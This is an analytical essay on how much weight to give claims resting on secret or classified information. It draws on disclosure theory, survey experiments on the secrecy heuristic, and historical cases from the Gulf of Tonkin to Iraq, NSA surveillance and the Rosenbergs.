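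Taken alone, though, the reply makes every objection look like proof of ignorance. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Anyone who had seen the secret material would agree with me.
2. You disagree.
3. So you have not seen it.

A critic usually does lack access to the secret information, but everyone knew that before he spoke, and it doesn't show that he is wrong. The same reply would also dismiss people who object for opposite reasons. Obama complained both of people who wanted to go in and "knock out Syria" and of people who wanted nothing to do with it, and neither group had been in the room. Most of the people who agreed with him hadn't been there either, so if lack of access discredits a critic's opinion, it should discredit a supporter's too.

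Step 1 is a prediction about everyone who has seen the material, so a single competent reader who disagrees is enough to refute it. Rose had already mentioned that Senator McCain and former President Clinton were asking why Obama had not acted earlier. Clinton may not have seen the latest intelligence, but after eight years as president he would have known that such decisions are complicated.

Claims based on secret information are hard to contest partly because the law may forbid the people who could rebut them from doing so. In a 2013 interview with Charlie Rose, Obama defended the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. *Obama Tells Charlie Rose Why He's Not Dick Cheney* (2013), a commentary in The Fiscal Times, points out that the companies involved were under orders not to talk and that the surveillance court's proceedings were secret. An ordinary citizen therefore could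 not go through the process that had persuaded the president. Fein gives an example from a Senate hearing that March, when Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency gathered any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper denied it, and later called this the "least untruthful" answer he could give. Anyone there who knew better would have had to reveal classified information to correct him in public.

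Such rules also distort what the public hears from insiders. An insider can agree with the minister publicly without revealing much, but one who disagrees has to explain why. Suppose ten people have read a report and four of them think the minister has misread it. The public may hear from several of the six who agree and from none of the four. Agreement among the insiders who speak is therefore weak evidence that all the insiders agree.

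People who hold secret information are sometimes right that a critic would change his mind if he saw it. Suppose a critic argues that an air raid would be safe because the target country has no modern air defences, but secret photographs show that missile batteries arrived last month. He would withdraw the argument if he saw the photographs. Secret information can refute a factual assumption behind an objection, but it cannot settle a disagreement about how much risk is worth taking.

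An honest speaker can often say which of a critic's assumptions he disputes without revealing how he knows. For example, he can say "your argument assumes that there are no air defences, and we have good reason to think there are". The critic then learns which part of his argument is in dispute, and other people with access to the information can confirm or deny that one point. A speaker who answers every objection with a general appeal to secret information is probably not consulting that information. He could give the same answer if he had none, so it does not lower his unsupported-claim rate, the probability that he would claim secret support when he has none.

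Everyone who read the secret file could agree with the speaker and still be wrong. Fein suspects that people who spend all day and night with secret reports of threats end up with a distorted view of the world. If he is right, a critic who is told "you would agree if you knew what I know" may indeed agree after reading the same reports, but that agreement may be a poor reason to believe the claim.

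### What a listener can infer from silence

Listeners suspect a minister who could publish his evidence but doesn't. Grossman and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed mathematically when this suspicion is justified. Grossman's example is a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot get away with lying, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. So he does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

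Suppose a minister has a secret file worth 9, 6 or 3, depending on how strongly it supports his claim, and the three values are equally likely. He wants listeners to value it as highly as possible. He can publish it or stay silent, but he cannot misdescribe it. If every minister stayed silent, listeners would expect the average, 6, so a minister with a 9 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean a 6 or a 3, which averages 4.5, so a minister with a 6 would publish too. Only a minister with a 3 would stay silent, and listeners could infer the file's value from his silence. Economists call this the unravelling argument, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies it to companies with good and bad news.

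If the disclosure argument applied to governments, an official who claimed to have proof but chose not to show it would almost certainly have weak proof. But the argument assumes that listeners know he has a file, that he can publish it without harm, and that he cannot lie about it. Grossman defends the last assumption by noting that honest sellers can offer a warranty, and that buyers will treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing. This defense does not cover classified reports, because nobody offers a warranty on them. Listeners need not ignore an official's summary of such a report, but they should not treat it as disclosure.

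Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not hurt the company's earnings. In his model, investors do not know whether a manager has any information, so silence may mean only that he has none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results but says nothing when the results are bad, and buyers cannot tell whether the tests went badly or were inconclusive.

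A legal ban on publishing has the same effect. Suppose the law bars half of all ministers from disclosing their files, whatever the files are worth, and listeners cannot tell which ministers it bars. Of every six ministers, three are barred, with files worth 9, 6 and 3, and three are free, with the same three kinds of file. The free ministers with a 9 and a 6 publish. That leaves four silent ministers, whose files are worth 9, 6, 3 and 3, so listeners should read silence as

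(9 + 6 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 5.25.

A free minister with a 6 still gains by publishing, because 6 is more than 5.25, but one with a 3 now does better by saying nothing.

| True value of the file | Listeners' estimate if every minister may publish | Estimate for a free minister when half are barred | Estimate for a barred minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

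A free minister with a weak file can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who is barred from speaking. Listeners read silence as 5.25, so a free minister with a 3 gains 2.25 because others are bound to secrecy, while a barred minister with a 9 loses 3.75. The free minister's gain shrinks as barred ministers become rarer. If the law bars only one in ten, listeners should read silence as 3.75.

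A minister who is free to publish strong evidence may also withhold it because publishing it would do harm. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* lists costly disclosure as a separate exception to unravelling, and disclosing intelligence may get an informant killed.

All this assumes that the restriction on disclosing the file has nothing to do with what the file contains. But governments often decide for themselves what to classify, and a minister whose file contains weak evidence has a reason to want it classified. If he could have the restriction lifted, his silence becomes suspicious again, and listeners should ask whether he has tried.

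### Publishing part of the file

Governments often publish a few items and keep the rest secret. Milgrom analyses a version of this in which a salesman has several facts about his product and the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one he has heard. He is not misled on average, because he knows how many facts the salesman started with.

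The listener usually doesn't know how many pieces of information a secret file contains. Milgrom assumes in his main result that a buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he doesn't explore what happens when the buyer can't.

How much released evidence should change a listener's mind depends on how many items it was chosen from. Suppose each item in a file supports the minister's claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the other items. The government has permission to release two items, and both support the claim. If the file contained only those two, the likelihood ratio would be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, and a listener who had given the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 70 per cent. But suppose the file contained ten items and the government looked for two that supported the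 claim. It would almost always find them if the claim were true, and about 85 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.2, and the listener should raise the probability only to about 33 per cent.

Officials could publish the same two items, both of which may be genuine, whether they had looked through only a few items or a great many. A listener should therefore ask how many they looked through. Officials can often answer that without revealing anything about the rest.

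### Should people trust official accounts by default?

Few people have time to test every claim, so their starting attitude matters. *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories* (Hayward 2023) describes the philosopher Neil Levy's view that people should defer to the institutions that present themselves as the ones to defer to, provided that the other institutions of civil society accept this. On his view, a citizen who does his own research usually lacks the knowledge to assess what specialists say. He may raise awkward questions, but he rarely shows that the official account is basically wrong, and any alternative he offers is likely to be less well informed. Levy adds that people rely on official information so much that general distrust would contradict the way they live.

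Hayward replies that people call something an "official story" only when somebody disputes it. They don't use the phrase for the rule that a passport application needs a photograph. Official information has a good record mostly because of undisputed matters like this, so that record may not apply to the few accounts under serious challenge.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 official accounts are false, and that half of the false ones and 2 per cent of the true ones face serious challenges. About 25 accounts are then challenged, and 5 of those are false. A challenged account is about twenty times as likely to be false as an official account picked at random, but it is still probably true. This favours critical receptiveness, the attitude Hayward recommends, over both automatic deference and disbelief. But the result depends on the public being better than chance at picking out false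 accounts. The official accounts of vaccines and climate change, two of Levy's examples, face persistent challenges although the evidence for them is very strong.

Hayward also thinks Levy underestimates the challengers. They may work in groups that include former diplomats or weapons inspectors, and they may ask only that dissenting experts get a hearing. An outsider who can't judge the science can still notice when an institution smears such experts instead of answering them. Interest groups can also capture the other institutions that are supposed to vouch for the official account. Hayward supports this with a detailed study of one organisation but warns against generalising too much from it.

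Lee Basham, another philosopher who rejects default trust in official accounts, thinks a cover-up can happen without anyone controlling the press. Editors and investigators may leave a well-supported suspicion alone because exposing it would harm society too much. Basham calls such truths toxic. This probably happens sometimes, but it is hard to say how often, because a suspicion that nobody investigates leaves little evidence either way.

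*A Case for Political Epistemic Trust* argues against asking citizens to become more vigilant. It claims that vigilance over-intellectualises trust and destroys much of its social value. It also claims that trusting speakers is less dangerous than people think, because a social norm of trustworthiness usually governs politicians and scientists more than self-interest does. It recommends making speakers more responsive to that norm instead. The claim about danger is weak when the information is secret, since people follow social norms partly because others notice violations, and others usually can't check a secret claim. The recommendation is more convincing, because a vigilant citizen has so little to examine.

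Secrecy also undermines Levy's main reason for deference, which is that many experts support an official account. Jäger quotes him as saying that epistemic authorities consist in "a distributed network of agents". Such a network is valuable largely because many people can look for mistakes. Suppose each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular error. If 200 researchers read a published study, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 28,000. If 12 officials read a classified report, the chance is 54 per cent. That chance is higher if the officials work in the same building and share the same assumptions, and an official who does notice the error may not be free to say so publicly.

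Endorsements from other institutions don't make up for this. A newspaper or university that accepts the government's account of a classified report has not read the report. By Goldman's inequality, its agreement adds no evidence unless the institution has some other way of finding out the truth.

Most official accounts are partly public, however, and Levy's argument still applies to the public part. A government might say that a nerve agent killed a group of villagers and that a named general gave the order. Independent laboratories may be able to test samples for the agent, and a layperson should normally accept their findings. But if the evidence against the general is an intercepted call that only a few officials have heard, the laboratories' agreement about the agent is no reason to believe that he gave the order.

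## Do people give secret information more weight than it deserves?

People may treat secrecy as a sign of accuracy, especially when they have no quick way to judge accuracy directly, even though a document can have either without the other. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments about American foreign policy. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly "if it is secret, it is probably good".

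### Three experiments with a label

In the first experiment, according to a news article from the time, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), the researchers recruited 97 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played a State Department adviser and said whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians running for office. They read one good thing and one bad thing about each man, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but appeared to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the bad item was classified and the good one widely available, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average recommendation was 2.53 (mildly against) when the bad item was secret and 3.01 (neutral) when the good item was. The difference is about 12 per cent of the scale's range.

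In the second experiment, 56 undergraduates at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to a summary by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The researchers described only one of the papers to each student as formerly classified, and they varied which one. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that students rated the quality of the "secret" paper at 7.46 on average and the "public" one at 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11, a difference of about 5 per cent of the range.

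The news article gives separate figures for the National Security Council's paper, which scored 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Together with the overall figures, these suggest that the secrecy label raised only this paper's score. The State Department's paper scored about 6.9 with either label, if both sets of figures describe the same rating and the two groups were equal in size. With only 28 students in each group, this difference between the papers could easily be due to chance, but so could part of the overall difference.

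The third experiment used a single document, a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reproduces the psychologists' description of the experiment. The psychologists told some participants that the memo had been secret and for the council's use only, and told others that it had always been public. The first group thought the memo was more useful, important and accurate, and that the council had acted more wisely in relying on it. Richey reports that people who rated the information more highly also tended to rate the decision more highly, with a correlation of 0.41.

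The researchers used identical text because real secret documents differ from public ones in many ways, such as their subject, sources and frankness. Someone who prefers a real intelligence report to a newspaper article may be responding to any of these. When everyone reads the same words and labels are assigned at random, any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance.

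However, the experiments did not ask participants to trust a speaker, such as a minister who wanted a war, and participants could read the text for themselves. A listener who hears only "a classified report proves it" has much less information to judge. The label might therefore influence him more, or he might be more suspicious because the speaker stands to gain. One of Schneier's readers, Petréa Mitchell, also notes that the researchers deliberately chose obscure subjects on which participants were unlikely to have opinions. The label may matter less on subjects that people have argued about for years.

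### Is it a mistake to trust the label?

In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, the three psychologists wrote that people tend to inflate the value of secret information "simply because it is secret". Their experiments don't establish this bias.

Richey summarises three explanations for the rule of thumb from their paper: secret information is sometimes better, people know from private life that secrets are often interesting, and governments behave as if their secrets were valuable. The first is a reason why the rule might work. Investors will pay for a tip about a company because other investors don't have it, and a general would rather have the enemy's actual orders than a newspaper's guess about them.

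A commenter on Richey's post, who signed as Dick Heuer, asked for evidence that a classified report of an event is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's report of the same event. (Richards Heuer was a CIA veteran who wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis.) Without such evidence, the commenter argued, nobody should call a preference for the classified report a bias. Kristan Wheaton, who also writes for the blog, replied that the participants had read the same information under both labels.

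Wheaton is right about the design, but identical words can deserve different amounts of trust. A student who reads a memo about Taiwan cannot check its facts, so it matters who wrote it and for whom. Nicholas Bohm, commenting on Schneier's post, points out that governments have long defended secret minutes as a way to keep discussion frank. If governments are right, a once-secret memo is probably more candid than one written for the public. Another commenter, Nicholas Weaver, adds that the author of a secret document can draw on secret sources as well as every public one. The participants had no reason to think that the labels had been assigned at random.

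Whether people overreact to secrecy depends on how much more accurate secret information is. If 70 per cent of secret assessments of some kind are accurate and 60 per cent of public ones are, a reader with nothing else to go on should be ten percentage points more confident in a secret one. A reader who becomes 25 points more confident is making a mistake, and so is one who ignores the label. Finding that readers rate secret and public assessments differently is therefore not enough to show that they overreact. The experimenter would also need old assessments whose accuracy is now known, and would have to ask readers for probabilities instead of ratings out of 11.

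An experimenter could test whether people give secrecy too much weight without knowing how accurate secret reports are. The experimenter could tell participants that a coin toss had decided which of two documents to stamp "secret", so they should ignore the stamp as a clue about the documents' origins. If they still rated the stamped document higher, they would be responding to the stamp itself. The experimenter could also give participants all the information they might have inferred from the stamp, such as the sources, the intended readers and how the predictions turned out. Any remaining effect of the stamp would then be an error.

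A real case resembles the coin toss. In 2003, the journalist Barton Gellman travelled with an American team searching for weapons in Iraq. The team seized a suspicious document, handwritten in Arabic with sketches of laboratory glassware, which turned out to be a high school science exercise on Boyle's law, the relation between the pressure and volume of a gas. The team attached it to a classified report, which made the exercise an American government secret. Boyle's law is accurate and appears in standard physics textbooks, but the classification didn't indicate whether the contents were true or already public.

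This odd accident shows what the label is for. Officials classify information because they think releasing it would do harm. A report from a hopeless informant may need as much protection as one from a good informant, because publishing either could expose its source. The label is therefore better evidence of how the government got something than of whether it is true. It also becomes weaker evidence as officials apply it more freely, a point another of Richey's commenters makes about people who classify documents just to be cautious.

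Secrecy can even make information less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* describes how American agencies often withhold analysis based entirely on public sources. Their reasons include copyright, habit and the mystique of secret intelligence. Fewer people then see the analysis, so its mistakes are less likely to be found and corrected. Readers who trust such a report because they assume it has secret sources are wrong about its origin.

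Judges may also react to the "secret" label. In an interview published by the University of Chicago Law School, a researcher says that challenges to secrecy on national security grounds succeed only about 5 or 6 per cent of the time, and suggests the secrecy heuristic as one reason. This is a conjecture, since a judge who felt unqualified to assess a security risk would also side with the government, whatever he thought of the document's quality.

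### Do people mind being kept in the dark?

If voters disliked secrecy strongly enough, officials would have a reason to avoid it. Polls suggest voters do dislike it. In a 2012 poll about how to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more Americans supported open military action than covert action. But people may oppose covert action because they expect it to fail or to involve ugly methods, and the polls cannot separate these reasons from a dislike of secrecy.

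In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) tried to separate them with three survey experiments, each on about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about two invented crises, one involving a dictator who tortures his people and the other a civil war that threatens to spread. In each, the American government intervened, for example by sending money and weapons to rebels or by sending a small military force. It told the public about one operation and kept the other completely secret. Respondents rated their approval of each operation from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had worked.

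The experiments differed in one added detail. In the second, some respondents read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed interfering. In the third, respondents who read about the secret operation also read that military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome. The table shows by how many points secrecy and success raised or lowered approval.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
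|---|---|---|---|
| 1: aid or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2: public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3: secrecy has no military use | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

People objected to secrecy, but success mattered much more. Even in the third experiment, success raised approval by more than twice as much as secrecy lowered it. Asking people twice might have exaggerated this difference, since the second question drew attention to the outcome. Myrick therefore repeated the first experiment on a fourth sample, giving the whole story at once and asking only once. The effect of secrecy was even smaller. Public opposition itself lowered approval, but Myrick found no evidence that it made secrecy less acceptable.

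The larger penalty in the third experiment suggests that people usually give the government some benefit of the doubt. When a story says only that an operation was secret, many readers probably assume that secrecy served a purpose. They are harsher when they learn that it served none. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports similar evidence about diplomacy. People generally disliked secret talks but accepted them more readily if they involved sensitive information or made agreement more likely. They were less tolerant if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

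Myrick's results need not conflict with those of Travers and colleagues, whose participants rated decisions more highly when they were based on secret information. The two studies tested different kinds of secrecy. In the Taiwan experiment the government had used a secret memo, while in Myrick's stories it hid its own actions from the public. People can value what spies find out and still resent a hidden war. This distinction weakens one conclusion that Travers and colleagues drew. They suggested that the secrecy of the National Security Agency's surveillance might lead the public to assume that it gathered valuable information, which would help to explain why a majority found phone tracking acceptable in a poll. But their experiments tested opinions of documents, and in Myrick's stories hiding a programme lowered approval of it.

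Myrick also told her respondents for certain whether the operation had succeeded. In real life, the public may have to rely on the officials who ran it for that information. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies quasi-secrecy, its term for officials selectively revealing secrets. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, messages from anonymous bureaucrats raised support for covert action compared with messages from identifiable sources. The paper's explanation is that people took the anonymous messages as a sign that the operation was succeeding. The political leanings of the source and the audience did not account for the effect.

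Some of these respondents may have reasoned sensibly. An official who leaks without permission may be saying what he thinks, whereas a spokesman says what his employer wants people to hear. But a government can arrange for somebody to speak anonymously, and a reader usually cannot tell an authorised leak from an unauthorised one. An anonymous official also risks less if the claim proves false, so listeners should expect more unsupported claims from such officials and treat what they say as weaker evidence. Finding out whether the respondents were too trusting would require comparing how often anonymous and named officials are right about such operations.

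### What secrets do to the people who hold them

Officials who read secret reports every day may overrate them too, though the evidence is mostly testimony from insiders. In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who had analysed the Vietnam War for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, warned Henry Kissinger about this. Kissinger was about to enter government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret.

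Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger about secret information, taken from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg said Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without the information. After about two weeks, he would get used to having it and think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how much the secret material left out and how often it was wrong. By then he would find it very hard to learn from anyone who lacked the clearances, because he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?"

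An official with secret information is right to ask what an adviser would say if she knew it too. This is Hall's rule for an analyst-expert, with the official supplying the extra information. But he cannot tell her what he knows, so he has to answer the question alone. For example, a historian might put the chance of a coup in some country at 10 per cent, while the official has read an intercepted message about a plot. He has to guess what her estimate would be if she had read it as well. He may be tempted to discard her estimate altogether, even though she knows which regiments stayed loyal in the last three attempts and he does not. Ellsberg thought the exercise so "torturous" that people give it up and stop listening to advisers.

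Ellsberg's account is one man's recollection of a private conversation, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war, so he was not a neutral observer of official secrecy. But he said he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his superiors and colleagues, and people rarely invent faults in themselves. Researchers could test for the effect by giving officials similar outside advice before and after they receive a clearance and measuring how much the advice changes their estimates. If Ellsberg was right, an insider's impatience with critics is poor evidence that the critics are wrong.

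Farrell (2012), in *Insider Knowledge*, doubts that insiders know much that outsiders don't. As a political scientist in Washington, he had attended many off-the-record discussions of foreign policy and almost never learned anything new about questions that interested him. Most of the people there had many subjects to cover and wanted a digestible summary, as well as news of who was getting which job. He agrees with the economist Paul Krugman that careful reading of public sources is usually at least as informative as inside access, and adds that people who all rely on the same few sources easily reinforce one another's illusions. He suspects that this, along with careerism and dishonesty, helped make Washington's foreign policy specialists nearly unanimous in favour of the Iraq war, though he was not in Washington then and pieced this together afterwards.

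Farrell's experience is of policy seminars, so it is weak evidence of what classified files contain. He also admits that there may be more important meetings he isn't invited to. Gregory Treverton, who worked with CIA officers in the 1970s, offers more direct evidence. He collected secret spy reports that were true but common knowledge outside the agency, though the officers running the spies didn't know this. One of his favourites was that the French were sceptical of NATO. Treverton picked the funniest examples, so his collection cannot show how common such reports were.

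Clay Shirky, a writer on technology, replied to Farrell that inside knowledge is plainly valuable in two kinds of case. In some, insiders control what will happen, as when Apple knows the release date of its next iPad. In others, they can observe something that outsiders cannot, as Amazon can with book sales. Shirky also distinguishes secrets, such as the Watergate story, from mysteries, such as the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, which he describes as "hiding in plain sight". Reporters can uncover a secret by finding hidden information, but to solve a mystery they have to make sense of what they can already see. He credits the phrase to Susan Landau, who was discussing why American intelligence failed to predict the fall of the Shah of Iran. A classified report may well settle where a country keeps its missiles, but is much less likely to settle whether the government will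 survive another five years.

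## How have such claims fared once the evidence came out?

Historians and official inquiries have now compared several famous claims with the secret files behind them. Benjamin's list already suggested that neither trust nor doubt is always right. The files also show where particular claims went wrong, and that some were partly true.

### Claims that failed or shrank

The Johnson administration said that North Vietnamese boats attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on the night of 4 August 1964. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) notes that nobody seriously doubts an attack on one of the ships two days earlier. Johnson answered the supposed second attack with air strikes, and Congress, with only two senators voting against, passed a resolution that he used to fight the Vietnam War.

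The public could see almost nothing for itself, because the events took place at sea in the dark and the most important evidence came from intercepted North Vietnamese messages. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called this evidence "unimpeachable" when senators questioned him in 1968.

The evidence for the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin looked much weaker from inside the government. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describes the evidence officials had. James Stockdale, a navy pilot flying overhead, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, radioed his superiors within hours that he doubted many aspects of the attack. The administration therefore relied on the intercepts, and its main proof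 was a translation in which NSA staff had joined two unrelated messages.

Hanyok found 122 relevant intelligence reports, but the NSA had used only 15 to support the official version. He concluded that no attack took place. The North Vietnamese navy spent that night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. NSA staff had left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of their summary reports, and the omitted intercepts showed what the North Vietnamese were really doing. The Vietnamese original of the main translation has disappeared.

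People still dispute how the selection came about. Hanyok thinks that NSA staff wanted to support the Navy's account and gave the administration only what fitted it, though he rejects a conspiracy to manufacture evidence. The NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), by its policy director Louis Giles, accepts his case that the attack did not happen but contests other statements in his study, and Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) answers it. If Hanyok is right, McNamara was vouching for evidence that other people had already filtered, though he could still have told the Senate about Herrick's doubts.

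Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made a much more detailed case about Iraq to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. He said that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trailers, had moved chemical weapons through a depot at Musayyib, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. He also promised that "solid sources" backed every statement.

Outsiders could look at the satellite pictures, reproduced in The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), and listen to intercepted conversations. But Powell did not name his defectors, and Democracy Now!'s *Powell Addresses the UN Security Council* pointed out the next day that much of the speech was impossible to verify. Inspectors were already testing some of its claims. By the end of February they had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a United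 Nations (2003) press release. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the council on 7 March that they had found no evidence of mobile weapons factories. Mohamed ElBaradei, whose nuclear inspectors had been to 141 sites, reported no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. But Iraq had still not properly accounted for its old anthrax, and Blix wanted months more to check when the invasion began less than two weeks later.

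The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the intelligence Powell had for his UN speech. He seems to have tried to get the speech right. He spent several days going over the draft with intelligence staff, and his own department's analysts flagged 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated. Of these, 28 were removed or changed enough to meet the objection, and the other ten were not.

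The claim about the trailers depended mainly on Curveball, an Iraqi defector. Intelligence agencies held 95 reports from his debriefings, but only one American intelligence official had met him before the war. After reading the draft, that official emailed a CIA colleague the day before the speech to warn that there were doubts about Curveball's identity and that another of the four sources on the trailers was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about that other source nine months earlier. The colleague replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He later told the committee that the concerns were already known at the CIA, but they never reached Powell, who cited all four sources to the council.

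Some of the errors were small, technical ones that an audience of diplomats could not have noticed. Powell said that Iraq was trying to make magnets of the same weight as the ones in its old uranium centrifuges. The weights did match, at 20 to 30 grams, but the old magnets of that weight contained samarium and cobalt, and Iraq now wanted a weaker alloy. When Iraq had used that alloy in a centrifuge design, the magnet weighed 60 grams.

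After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 (Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, 2004). It found no credible sign that production had resumed. The group investigated Musayyib and found no chemical weapons activity there. But it also judged that Saddam meant to restart the programme once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. American intelligence was also right that Iraq's new missiles broke the UN range limit. Inspectors had overseen the destruction of 34 of them by the time Blix spoke.

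One of Powell's statements matched the intelligence but was still misleading. He said that Saddam had authorised field commanders to use chemical weapons, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence confirmed that secret reports indicated this. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible evidence that units in the field knew of such a plan, or that Iraq had the weapons.

The main remaining dispute is over why this happened. The committee blamed "group think" and found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations, but three of its Democratic members thought it had failed to describe how intense the pressure was. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008) presented a second report comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence they had at the time. The committee's majority concluded that statements about a nuclear programme mostly matched the agencies'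 estimates but left out the disagreements behind them, and that the intelligence did not support statements suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

The third claim held up only in part. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's programmes had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist plots worldwide (Simeone, *NSA Chief*, 2013). Officials soon gave the number as 54.

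US officials publicly described only a few of the terrorism cases in which they said surveillance had helped, and offered Congress the rest in secret. MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013) lists plots against the New York subway, a Danish newspaper and the New York Stock Exchange, and a man in the United States who was financing terrorists. Reporters could check these cases against court records, and found that prosecutors had never charged anyone with plotting to bomb the exchange.

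The public debate was mostly about one programme, which collected the phone records of nearly all Americans, but the 54 cases also covered another that gathered internet data. The NSA's deputy director said that phone records had contributed in 12 cases, according to the Associated Press (2013). At a Senate hearing that October, Patrick Leahy asked Alexander whether he agreed that the 54 "were not all plots" and that only 13 had some link to the United States. Alexander said yes, according to a transcript published by the national security blog emptywheel. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he also put the number of plots foiled by the phone records at one or perhaps two.

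The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the phone programme with access to classified material. In January 2014 it reported, as quoted by Courthouse News, that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The closest to a success was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

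Two of the Board's five members, Elisebeth Collins Cook and Rachel Brand, dissented in statements listed by Free Government Information. They thought the programme could be useful even when it did not stop a plot, for instance by quickly showing that foreign terrorists had no contacts in the country. The internet programme did much better. In a second report that July, the Board counted about 30 cases in which that programme had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots. So the figure of 54 had some basis, but officials used it to defend the programme that had contributed least.

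### Claims that doubters wrongly dismissed

American prosecutors accused Julius Rosenberg, an engineer, and his wife Ethel of conspiring to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A jury convicted them in 1951, and the government executed them in 1953. The evidence at trial came largely from confessed accomplices, chiefly Ethel's brother David Greenglass and his wife Ruth. Greenglass was hoping for a lighter sentence, and prosecutors never charged Ruth. Many people reasonably found such witnesses hard to trust, and some concluded that the government had framed the couple.

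The government had better evidence, which it kept out of court. In the Venona project, Army codebreakers had read Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. The cables described an agent code-named "Antenna" and later "Liberal", whom the FBI identified as Julius Rosenberg. The NSA published the cables in 1995. Julius's Soviet handler, Alexander Feklisov, confirmed in 1997 that Julius was a spy. In 2008 Morton Sobell, who had been tried with the Rosenbergs, admitted that he and Julius had spied.

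People who inferred from the thin public case against Julius Rosenberg that no other evidence existed were wrong. Their inference would have been sound if prosecutors had been free to use everything they had, but prosecutors were protecting a codebreaking secret. Soviet agents had already told Moscow about it before the trial began. For decades afterwards, the secrecy hid far more from the American public than from the Soviet government.

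The same files weaken the case against Ethel. Greenglass had testified that she typed up his notes on the atomic bomb. Half a century later he said he did not remember her doing so and had taken the detail from his wife. In a 1950 memo, released in 2024, a Venona codebreaker wrote that Ethel knew about her husband's work but did not engage in it herself. Some historians still think she helped to recruit her brother. Julius's importance is also in dispute. The judge blamed the couple for putting the bomb in Soviet hands, but Julius seems to have passed on much more about military electronics than about the bomb. Someone who learned only that the government had strong secret evidence against "the Rosenbergs" would have been misled about Ethel.

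The American warnings about Ukraine were easier to check because they concerned the near future. In December 2021 officials said Russia might attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. Russian forces invaded six days later.

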